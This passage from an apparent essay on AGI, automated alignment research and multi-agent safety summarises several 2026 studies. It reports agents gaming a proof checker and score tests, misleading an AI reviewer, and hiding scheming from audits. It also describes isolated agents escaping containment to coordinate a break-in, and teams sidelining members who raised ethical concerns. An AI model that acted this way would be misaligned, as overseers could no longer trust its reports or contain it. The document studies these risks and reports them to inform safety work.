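With $k = 2$, the formula reaches infinity after exactly one year, which no real system could do. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might come after human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect such growth to flatten into an S-shaped curve as it runs into physical and economic limits. They can't say at what level it would flatten.

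The formula does not require $A$ to be a general ability. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at chess by learning from games against itself, with each version producing better training data for the next. This loop improved its play but never taught it to do anything except play board games. AI research is a much wider job than chess, but it may not need much brilliance. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms, at least threefold a year, to many small improvements.

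The strongest reason to expect a low $k$ is that research gets harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They reply that training more human researchers is expensive and takes years, whereas a developer could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after little more than a year of growth in computing power and efficiency. But those AI researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

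### When a fifth of the work stays slow

Uneven ability limits the loop in a way that is easy to calculate. If AI does a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project runs faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

When AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the project takes $0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28$ of the original time, so it runs about 3.6 times faster.

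| Share of work that AI speeds up | AI is ten times faster | AI is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit |

An AI system that did 80% of the work ten times faster but couldn't help with the rest would make a project about 3.6 times faster overall, so it would be less useful than one that did everything four times faster. The uneven system could also catch people off guard, because if it learned to do the remaining 20% just as fast, the project would go from 3.6 times its original speed to 10 times.

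The calculation assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same, but a laboratory might change it. If AI is excellent at running experiments but poor at choosing them, researchers can run many more and choose less carefully, as long as they have enough computing power.

Suppose that AI can speed up 80% of the research that makes models more capable, but only 40% of alignment research. In one year, capability research would make as much progress as it used to make in 3.6 years, and alignment research as much as it used to make in 1.6. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has measured either share, but there are good reasons to expect the two shares to differ.

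### Why alignment may speed up less

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has an answer that experts can check and agree on. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, like deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The troublesome ones are those that people systematically misjudge, so that a model trained on their judgements learns the same mistakes.

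Progress in capability research is mostly easy to measure. Researchers train a model, score it on a benchmark, change something and try again. Alignment researchers most need to know whether a powerful model will do something terrible once people rely on it, and nobody can safely find out by trying. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, add that a model may hide its misbehaviour, which makes it hard to tell whether safety is improving.

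The contrast is not absolute, since plenty of alignment work consists of writing code. Capability research may also become fuzzier. Genewein and colleagues describe an "Evaluation Problem" in which models are exhausting existing benchmarks and nobody knows how to build a practical test of general ability far above the human level. Even a crisp test can fail when AI systems optimise hard against it. In a case study they cite, agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures, and one found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, while some protested and tried to alert the organisers. If problems like this slow capability research too, the gap between 3.6 and 1.6 will shrink.

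### Ten studies with one flaw

Many researchers hope to use AI agents to do the alignment research that people can't do fast enough. Bowkis and colleagues examine a version of this plan in which developers first build agents that can run alignment experiments, and confirm that these agents aren't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing an aim of their own. People and agents then study the next, more capable generation and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, that generation helps study its successor. People hand over more of the work each time, until agents do most of it.

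The plan relies on every estimate in this chain being right. If each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, the chance that ten in a row avoid this error is $0.95^{10}$, about 60%.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Someone has to judge what each experiment implies about a more powerful model, then combine many experiments into one estimate. Both are fuzzy tasks that people do badly. Combining the evidence is especially risky because studies can share a hidden flaw.

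Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and that ten studies all find it safe. A study always clears a safe model. It catches a scheming one half the time if its method works, but there is a 20% chance that the method doesn't work, in which case it clears every model. A single study therefore clears a scheming model 60% of the time. Whether ten studies are much better than one depends on whether their methods fail independently:

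$$\text{ten different methods: } 0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%$$

$$\text{one shared method: } 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5^{10} \approx 20\%$$

These are the chances that all ten studies would miss the scheming in a model that is scheming. After ten reassuring results, the probability that the model is scheming is about 0.6% if the studies used different methods and 17% if they shared one. Someone who read the studies one at a time could find each of them competent and still misjudge the overall probability by a factor of nearly 30.

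Human researchers make the same mistakes, as Bowkis and colleagues accept. They give five reasons why errors in AI research would be harder to catch:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice.
- Agents make mistakes that no person would think to look for. One might name a file "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under study that it is facing a test.
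- Copies of one model share the same blind spots, so their studies are less independent than studies by different people.
- Agents produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.
- The arguments may eventually become too difficult for people to follow.

Other sciences recover from errors like these because later experiments expose them. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and the mistake hurt nobody. In alignment, an error might not come to light until a dangerous model is released. Bowkis and colleagues therefore conclude that agents have to be good at fuzzy research before anyone relies on them for it. Debate and similar checking methods might help to train them, but existing versions don't specify how to combine pieces of evidence that share assumptions.

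### The reply from those who favour automation

A common reply is that training on more kinds of checkable tasks will also improve models at uncheckable ones. For instance, models already write well, although good writing has no formal definition. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so this success is weak evidence of how well models will do at tasks people judge badly.

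Research done by AI agents may also be easier to inspect in some ways. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave detailed logs, and that developers can monitor the agents continuously, which human employees would not tolerate. These records help more with finding out what an agent did than with deciding whether its conclusion was right.

The best evidence for automation comes from work on faults that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten such faults to fix in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in documents. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single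 chip and shared their results.

The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on several benchmarks, which made it hard to score well by fixing only one version of a fault. A method that closed 81% of the gap to a perfect score on one benchmark and 1% on another would have an ordinary average of 41%, but a geometric mean of 9%. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

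Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had published on these faults and had up to eight hours to devise a method. On all seven faults the people tackled, the agents' best method beat the people's methods, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the ability to test many ideas is part of the reason to use agents, which cost about $4 an hour. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

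In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on this data scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is encouraging for plans in which each generation aligns the next. However, Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on this kind of audit, so its data may have been less effective against faults the audit didn't cover.

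The agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance. Eight involved attempts to mislead the AI reviewer that approved each method. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, but the monitor may have missed other cheating.

Chen and colleagues limit their claim to faults with good tests and cite Bowkis and colleagues on the rest. They suggest that people choose or build the tests, let agents search for methods, and then refine what the agents find. This division of labour suits an uneven system well, but it leaves the slow work to people. Chen and colleagues also warn that the worst faults may appear only during days of autonomous work, where each experiment takes far longer than half an hour, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

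### How much research does AI do now?

Developers would know more about this gap if they measured how much AI speeds up each kind of research. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures.

| Type | What to track |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on research tasks; how it compares with people and mixed teams; whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; signs of misalignment; gains in computing efficiency |
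| Surveys | Staff estimates of productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work under different levels of review; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Organisation | Number and performance of researchers; uses of computing power; computing's share of research spending; actions AI may take without approval |

They are especially interested in what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by freeing people to check more work, or widen it by producing more work than they can check. They recommend that companies compare safety teams with other teams, because a single company-wide figure could hide a growing imbalance.

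Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers AI's share of research, the oversight of agents and the use of computing power. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. These figures come from about 15,000 tasks in company records, which Claude itself rated.

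How much AI speeds up research overall also depends on the work it doesn't lead. Suppose Claude does the 26% of work it leads ten times faster, doubles the speed of another 64% and has no effect on the last 10%. Research would then run about 2.2 times faster. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI multiplied their output by about four. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes the true figure is somewhat lower, because developers tend to overestimate such gains.

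Outsiders can't settle the question yet. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Both organisations remain very uncertain how to interpret that evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it. The bottleneck table supports this criticism, since it shows that a large speed-up is possible at 80% automation, while people are still indispensable.

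The published figures are less informative about safety research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives safety work's share of research computing in one week. That share is a poor measure of effort because safety work often needs less computing than training a model. The oversight figures are more informative. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer.

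Claude's abilities have also become less uneven in at least one respect. *When AI builds itself*, as summarised in *RSI Is the New AGI*, reports that between September 2025 and May 2026, Claude's coding agent went from solving just under 80% of trivial problems to about 90%, and from under 20% of open-ended problems to 76%. The gap shrank from about 60 points to 14. Part of this narrowing was inevitable, because a score near 90% has little room to rise. Still, open-ended work did not become the lasting bottleneck it plausibly could have been.

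### Will the unevenness go away?

Genewein and colleagues list as an open question whether jaggedness is "a fundamental theoretical property, or an artifact of comparing against human performance". Evolution made people very good at seeing and moving, and mediocre at long division. A machine that improved steadily at all three by some neutral standard would overtake people at division first, and would look jagged only because the human baseline is uneven. With further progress it would overtake them at everything. If jaggedness is fundamental, some weaknesses could remain however much computing power a developer adds.

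An artefact of this kind would still matter for automating research, because people have to do whatever AI can't, so a machine's weaknesses relative to people determine which tasks stay slow. But this bottleneck and any safety it provided would be temporary. If Soares is right about a sharp left turn, AI could even gain the missing skills together.

The difference between crisp and fuzzy tasks seems harder to remove, because it comes from the lack of a reliable training signal, which more computing power doesn't supply. Judgement might still improve along with the skills that developers can train directly. The strong correlations between benchmarks seem to support this but can't establish it, because every benchmark is a task that someone knows how to score. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, so that the examiners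 know the right conclusion but the agents don't. If agents that are better at coding are also much better at these judgements, the plan to automate alignment becomes far more credible.

Until then, uneven ability threatens this agenda more than it helps. It does slow an intelligence explosion and lets agents fix measurable faults while people make the difficult judgements. But the plan eventually requires AI to make those judgements too, and sceptics about general intelligence have less reason than anyone to expect that skill to develop alongside the others. Developers can compensate by slowing capability research. With the shares in the earlier example, it would have to run at about 44% of its possible speed for alignment research to keep up.

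## What if general ability appears only in groups of systems?

A laboratory that automates its research will probably run many AI agents at once. If these agents can pass each task to one that is good at it, the group could have broad ability even though every member is a specialist. Developers mostly train and test models one at a time, so alignment methods that work on each agent might fail on the group.

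### Comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a future in which many AI services together provide general ability and no single agent needs to have it. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". A translation service, for example, takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. Extensive knowledge of history and engineering might improve its translations, but wouldn't give it plans of its own.

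Some services would design, test and monitor other services. Drexler expects them to widen the range of tasks AI can do until it covers nearly everything people want done, without any agent that rewrites itself. He calls the result comprehensive AI services (CAIS) and says "comprehensive" is effectively equivalent to the "general" in AGI. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he explained that he avoids the term AGI because people use it to mean an AGI agent.

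He argues that this arrangement is safe, starting from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If so, a very intelligent system can have a small goal that ends when the job is done, which gives it little reason to gather resources or resist shutdown. He also denies that a group of services is one big agent. A customer can ask one service to look for flaws in another's plan, or get plans from two competitors and compare them.

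In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo thought these ideas were important but doubted many of the conclusions. Critics have raised three main objections. A single agent may work better than a collection of services. Services get harder to make safe as they get more powerful, so dividing up the work still leaves the problem of aligning each part. And somebody may build an AGI agent anyway, perhaps out of services, to get ahead.

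Drexler concedes much of the last objection. He thinks people will probably build AGI agents unless someone prevents it. Advanced services would make the agents easier to build, he thinks, but could also help people control them. He sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. He also warns that services working together could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

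Drexler's forecast of how AI would develop was partly wrong. He doubted that training one system on tasks as different as conversation, driving and AI research would offer a compelling advantage. Language models now hold conversations, write software and solve research problems in mathematics. But developers increasingly run these models in groups. Drexler's later review of his report, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, still holds that a flexible system of services can have general intelligence.

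### Patchwork AGI

Drexler offered CAIS partly as a design that people should choose. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) worry that something similar could appear without anyone planning it. Their "patchwork AGI" is a network of agents, none of them an AGI, whose complementary skills let them together do what an AGI could. They think it might form gradually as agents gain skills, or suddenly when someone introduces better software for dividing up tasks, and that people might not recognise it at first.

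Their main reason to expect this is economic. The most advanced models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough, and this creates demand for many specialised agents. Suppose an advanced model costs $1 per task, while a specialist costs 5 cents and succeeds 90% of the time. Trying the specialist first and passing on its failures costs

$$\$0.05 + 0.1 \times \$1 = \$0.15$$

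per task on average, provided that someone can tell when the specialist has failed. This supports the prediction that specialists will be common. But the cheapest arrangement still includes the advanced model, so the argument doesn't establish that every member of the network will be narrow.

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the division of labour with a financial report. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to find market news and company filings, a third to extract figures such as revenue from the filings, and a fourth to analyse trends by running code. The coordinator then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have written alone. This example is now dated, because a single agent built on a current model can do all these jobs if it has the same tools. The hypothesis is more plausible for projects that are still too large or varied for any one agent.

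They suggest recognising a patchwork AGI by looking for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of task. Observers could track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, how often new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether groups settle into stable, closely connected "intelligence cores". The last sign could give false alarms, since a payment service and its regular customers would also form a stable cluster.

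### From the agent to the network

This hypothesis keeps the idea of general intelligence but applies it to a network rather than a single agent. Tomašev and colleagues say that a network's abilities must be broad enough to satisfy "a general-intelligence threshold", so someone must still choose which tasks count and how to weight them. The hypothesis requires only particular skills, spread across agents that can find each other and work together. It doesn't assume one underlying ability or breadth in any single agent. Someone who agrees with LeCun that all intelligence is specialised could therefore accept the hypothesis and object only to its name.

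We could also call the whole network one system with breadth, like the machine made of ten exam programs. The important difference for safety is ownership. One company owns the exam machine and can test it or switch it off, whereas the agents in a network may belong to thousands of owners.

It is less clear whether a network would have goals. Tomašev and colleagues compare some groups of agents to corporations, which can pursue aims different from their employees' aims. They compare others to financial markets, where everyone acts for their own reasons and nobody chooses the result. A market-like network might cause a crash, but it wouldn't try to avoid shutdown. It could still make a power-seeking agent more dangerous by selling that agent the skills it lacks, as hired help did in the earlier calculation.

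### Coordination is a skill too

A collection of specialists is useful only if they can work together. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) separates having the specialists from getting them to work together, in an economic model of firms that employ people, AI agents or both. The model starts from the same idea of intelligence as the formula for universal intelligence, which Legg co-authored.

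In their main example, each worker has a score for coding and a score for writing. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, which stays low if either average is low:

$$L = \frac{2}{1/y_1 + 1/y_2}$$

A coder who scores 9 in coding and 1 in writing has a competence of 1.8 alone, and so does a writer with the reverse scores. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills, so its competence is 5. Imas and colleagues call this gain "mosaic intelligence".

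The firm's best size depends on $c$, its members' average ability to coordinate:

$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-c} - 1$$

| Average coordination | Best number of members |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| Above 1 | No limit |

In Imas and colleagues' illustrative example, improving coordination from 0.75 to 0.90 adds about ten members, while a smaller improvement from 0.90 to 0.99 adds more than 150. If real groups of agents behave like this, a modest improvement in coordination could greatly increase what they can do together.

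Tests of individual agents could easily miss that skill. The coordinator in the example scores only 1 at both coding and writing, the worst of anyone, yet adding one to a firm of three coders and three writers raises the firm's output from about 83 to 91.

AI agents still seem to coordinate poorly. Imas and colleagues cite research in which groups of language models failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and an estimate by OpenAI's Noam Brown that coordination between agents accounts for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs. This is evidence that a patchwork AGI does not exist yet, though agents may get better at coordinating. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) notes that many agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

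Agents can also coordinate when nobody wants them to. Imas and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. The agents found a shared store of software packages, turned it into a message board and posted 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is evidence that agents can organise themselves without a designer connecting them, though it is a long way from general intelligence.

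### Safe agents in less safe teams

Agents that behave well individually may behave worse as a team, even though they could catch each other's mistakes. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten business consulting projects and two software projects. Teams based on Claude Opus 4.1 did better than a single copy of the model at meeting business goals, but worse at following the ethical principles in its constitution. In some consulting teams, agents ignored colleagues who raised ethical concerns and then stopped emailing them.

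Shen and colleagues conclude that "alignment does not compose by default", but their results varied between models. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethical gap nearly disappeared in the consulting projects and one software project, but it was as large as before in the other software project. The GPT models they tested mostly had no gap.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause using five newer and older Claude models. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 or less per patient.

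No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within the budget. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445 across all 100 patients. Staying within the budget means treating at most 14, which would catch half the cases at best. The experiment therefore measures which goal the agents put first.

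A single agent did the whole job in one condition, and a manager divided it among eight coders in the other. The teams caught fewer cases than the single agents. The gap was largest, at 59 percentage points, for the most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. The same model had the smallest gap, at 3 points, in a second task, which was to recommend news without spreading misinformation. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted the team's behavior from the single agent's score or from the team's score on another task.

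Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished sepsis program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. This is good evidence for the explanation on the sepsis task, although a statistical adjustment can't prove cause and effect. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

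The attempted fixes also suggest that the problem lies in how responsibility is assigned. Neither a group chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably closed the gap. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't work well either. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program worked better, especially when the manager also wrote down the safety requirements for everyone.

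These teams had one client, but Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that each worked for a different person and had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared these groups with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. The table gives their results for Claude Opus 5.

| Setting | Measure of success | Coordinator | Separate agents that could communicate |
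|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Value of finished fixes, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the computing task, many agents in large groups did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular person's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

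These are coordination failures, and most had little to do with safety. When Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic's agents clearer rules about urgent bookings, the success rate of the Opus 5 groups rose from 71% to 95%, well above the coordinator's. But a network of agents with different owners may have nobody with the authority to set such rules.

### Changes that tests of single agents can miss

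*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which individual behaviour stayed almost the same while group results changed a lot. Groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number in their prompts, and in the other, each saw a different number. Both conditions used the same set of prompts overall, so they differed only in how the agents were grouped.

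Agents based on the model Sol chose option A 160 times out of 216 in the first condition and 158 times in the second. But no group completed all eight jobs when its members saw the same number, while nine of the 24 groups did when their members saw different numbers. With Gemini, one group completed them all with the same number and 13 did with different numbers. This is probably because agents with the same number tended to make the same choice and get in each other's way. Testing the agents one at a time would have shown almost no difference between the conditions.

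A group could also change suddenly after a small change in its surroundings. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how agents come to take different roles. Pairs of agents repeatedly play a game in which each chooses to go or defer, like two drivers at a narrow bridge.

| | Other agent goes | Other agent defers |
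|---|---|---|
| **You go** | −1 | 6 |
| **You defer** | 2 | 3 |

If both agents choose at random with equal chances, each gets 2.5 on average. If one always goes first and the other always defers, the average across the two is 4. Agents gain from having roles, but they need a way to tell who has which. In the model, each agent gets a noisy signal about how its history compares with its partner's. An agent that has often gone first is more likely to go first again, which strengthens the signal next time.

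Whether this feedback produces lasting roles depends on what Puelma Touzel calls the loop gain, the product of four factors:

- how long an agent's identity persists
- how well the agent uses the signals it receives
- how clearly the platform transmits them
- how strongly the group's conventions link identity to roles.

Small differences between agents fade if the loop gain, the product of the factors, is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. Suppose the factors are 2, 1, 0.8 and 0.6, so the loop gain is 0.96. If the platform's owner improves the signal from 0.8 to 0.85, the loop gain rises to 1.02 and roles appear, although no agent has become more capable. A test of each agent's ability would cover at most the second factor.

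The model predicts that when there are several kinds of role, they may appear one after another or in a sudden avalanche. Puelma Touzel proposes tracking how agents' identities vary together across the group, which could reveal in advance which pattern will occur. He also connects the model to patchwork AGI, but that step is speculative because the model explains how agents could divide up roles, and a group can do that without becoming generally intelligent, as drivers do at a narrow bridge.

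### Which methods carry over?

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for networks of agents:

- **Market design.** Agents trade in a controlled environment, under identities that link them to legal owners. Automatic brakes slow or stop activity when it becomes dangerous.
- **Baseline agent safety.** Every agent meets minimum standards, including alignment and reliable shutdown, before it can take part.
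- **Monitoring and oversight.** People and software watch the whole network for collusion and sudden gains in ability.
- **Regulation.** Laws assign liability, insurers charge more for risky agents, and authorities prevent any group of agents from gaining too much power.

One market rule would make agents pay a deposit that they lose if they misbehave. Suppose an agent's owner could gain $100 by cheating, but has a 5% chance of getting caught and losing both the gain and the deposit. Cheating pays on average unless the deposit is more than

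$$\frac{0.95 \times \$100}{0.05} = \$1{,}900$$

A large enough deposit could deter an owner who wants money, but not one who wants to cause damage. The controlled environment also has what Tomašev and colleagues call a leakage problem. Agents are useful only if they can affect the outside world, but every connection that lets them do so is a possible way out. The agents in the July tests communicated through a software store that nobody had intended as a connection.

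The second layer consists mostly of methods for single agents. These methods are still necessary, because a dishonest member makes a team worse, but each is incomplete when agents work together.

| Method | What it does for one agent | What a group also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Makes that agent less likely to cause harm | Someone responsible for the combined result |
| Corrigibility | Lets people stop that agent | A way to stop work it has passed to others |
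| Interpretability | Helps explain that agent's decisions | Records of messages between agents |
| Containment | Limits what that agent can reach | Control over the connections between agents |
| Scalable oversight | Helps people check that agent's work | Checks on how separate pieces of work fit together |
| Capability tests | Measure that agent's skills | Tests of the whole team with its tools |

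For example, a warehouse robot might allow itself to be switched off, but only after handing its remaining deliveries to another system. Helpers that people can't stop are already a problem for the theory of corrigible agents, and the problem becomes routine when agents delegate most of their work.

Legal thresholds have a similar gap, because a rule based on the computing used to train one model could fail to cover a network of a hundred smaller models, even if the network were more dangerous. Testing the network is also hard, because 20 agents can form more than a million different teams. A company can test the few teams it plans to use, but on an open network, where agents choose their own partners, overseers would have to rely much more on monitoring and on limiting what agents can do together.

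## What do sceptics of AGI propose instead, and what does it leave out?

Several critics of AGI think AI safety should consist mostly of old ideas from safety engineering, such as monitoring machines and limiting what they can reach. They would rather make a particular product safe for a particular job than align a machine that can do anything. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, takes the prospect of AGI seriously, but he also wants an alternative to general-purpose agents. He would build a system with broad knowledge and no goals.

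### Building for one task

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that nobody can make a system safe without knowing what it is for (*The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarised by Jaiswal, 2025, under the same title). They call the systems produced in the pursuit of AGI "unscoped and thus unsafe", because engineers can't design proper tests for a product whose uses nobody has defined. They want engineers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. Their paper also traces the pursuit of AGI to the eugenics movement, but the argument about testing doesn't depend on that history.

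Defining AGI more precisely doesn't answer the sceptics' objection. On a podcast in December 2025, the AI critics Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accused Hendrycks and colleagues of trying to hide it with their definition. They have a point, since engineers can use a list of ten abilities to check what a system can do but not to decide what anyone should use it for.

In *Frugal AI*, Gebru (2026) compares older speech recognition software with OpenAI's Whisper, a large model that both transcribes and translates. The older software made mistakes, but it didn't make up whole passages, as Whisper sometimes does. In one case, Whisper turned a remark about a necklace into a claim that a man with a "terror knife" had killed people. Doctors have used Whisper for patient notes, which nobody can check against the recording if it isn't kept.

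This example supports only part of her argument. Transcription has a right answer, so people could show that Whisper was wrong, which is harder to do with a chatbot's advice. But transcription is also a fairly narrow, well-defined task, and Whisper still produced text that wasn't in the audio.

Even a very narrow tool can fail if its developers test it badly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe sepsis-prediction software from the company Epic. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help in warning a doctor who doesn't yet suspect it.

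The larger difficulty for Gebru and Torres is that the most widely used AI systems are broad models, and customers like that breadth. Gebru herself says that when Meta announced a single model that could translate 200 languages, investors told some small companies working on African languages to close. Potential customers told the companies to come back when they covered more languages. In response, she proposes a federation of small organisations that share data and offer all their languages through one interface.

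That would give customers breadth without a single broad model, much as Drexler's services would. It suits translation, where the language of the text determines which specialist to use. It would be harder to organise for a job that needs several specialists at once, and teams of agents can behave worse than their members alone. A company can also keep a broad model and limit what customers can use it for.

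### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that oversight loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample.

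We can calculate how much these reviews could establish. Suppose a physician finds no serious errors in $n$ cases. The highest error rate $p$ that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 faultless cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500, it could be 0.6%, or about one patient in 170. The reviews are therefore good at finding common errors but poor at finding rare ones. The short list of treatments helps with rare errors by limiting the harm a single bad prescription can do.

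The same calculation supports Gebru and Torres. An assistant with 1,000 different uses would need 500,000 reviewed cases to give the same assurance about each. Developers could review fewer if good performance in one use were strong evidence of good performance in the others, but a model's abilities and values carry over only partly.

Working on one use at a time also lets people decide what counts as good behaviour for that use. For example, a search assistant should give the user the answer, but a tutor that hands a pupil the finished answer has failed at its job. This is a good reason to do some alignment work separately for medicine, driving and education. Utah has also approved pilots for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), and can set different conditions for each.

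However, sector-specific safety is only as strong as the sector's rules. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived those requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Much of patients' protection therefore comes from the conditions of each pilot programme.

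### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have a much longer record, which Narayanan and Kapoor use as evidence that safety can benefit a company commercially. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader in safety, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Regulators set fairly light rules, but companies knew they could lose permission to operate.

This caution also slowed progress. Each improvement let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, where they collected better data for the next improvement. Safety limited how much bigger each step could be than the last, so the process took more than two decades.

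An excellent average is compatible with terrible performance in rare situations. Suppose human drivers are equally likely to crash on every mile. A driverless car has 87% fewer crashes than they do on 999 miles out of every 1,000, and 50 times as many on the remaining mile. Its crash rate, as a share of the human rate, is

$$0.999 \times 0.13 + 0.001 \times 50 \approx 0.18$$

which is 82% lower overall. Even in a single, well-defined job like driving, a good overall record can therefore hide situations that the system handles badly.

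One advantage of regulating AI sector by sector is that regulators can use licences. They could take away Cruise's licence without stopping Waymo because they knew which company ran which cars. They don't have this kind of control over a model that anyone can download.

### AI as normal technology

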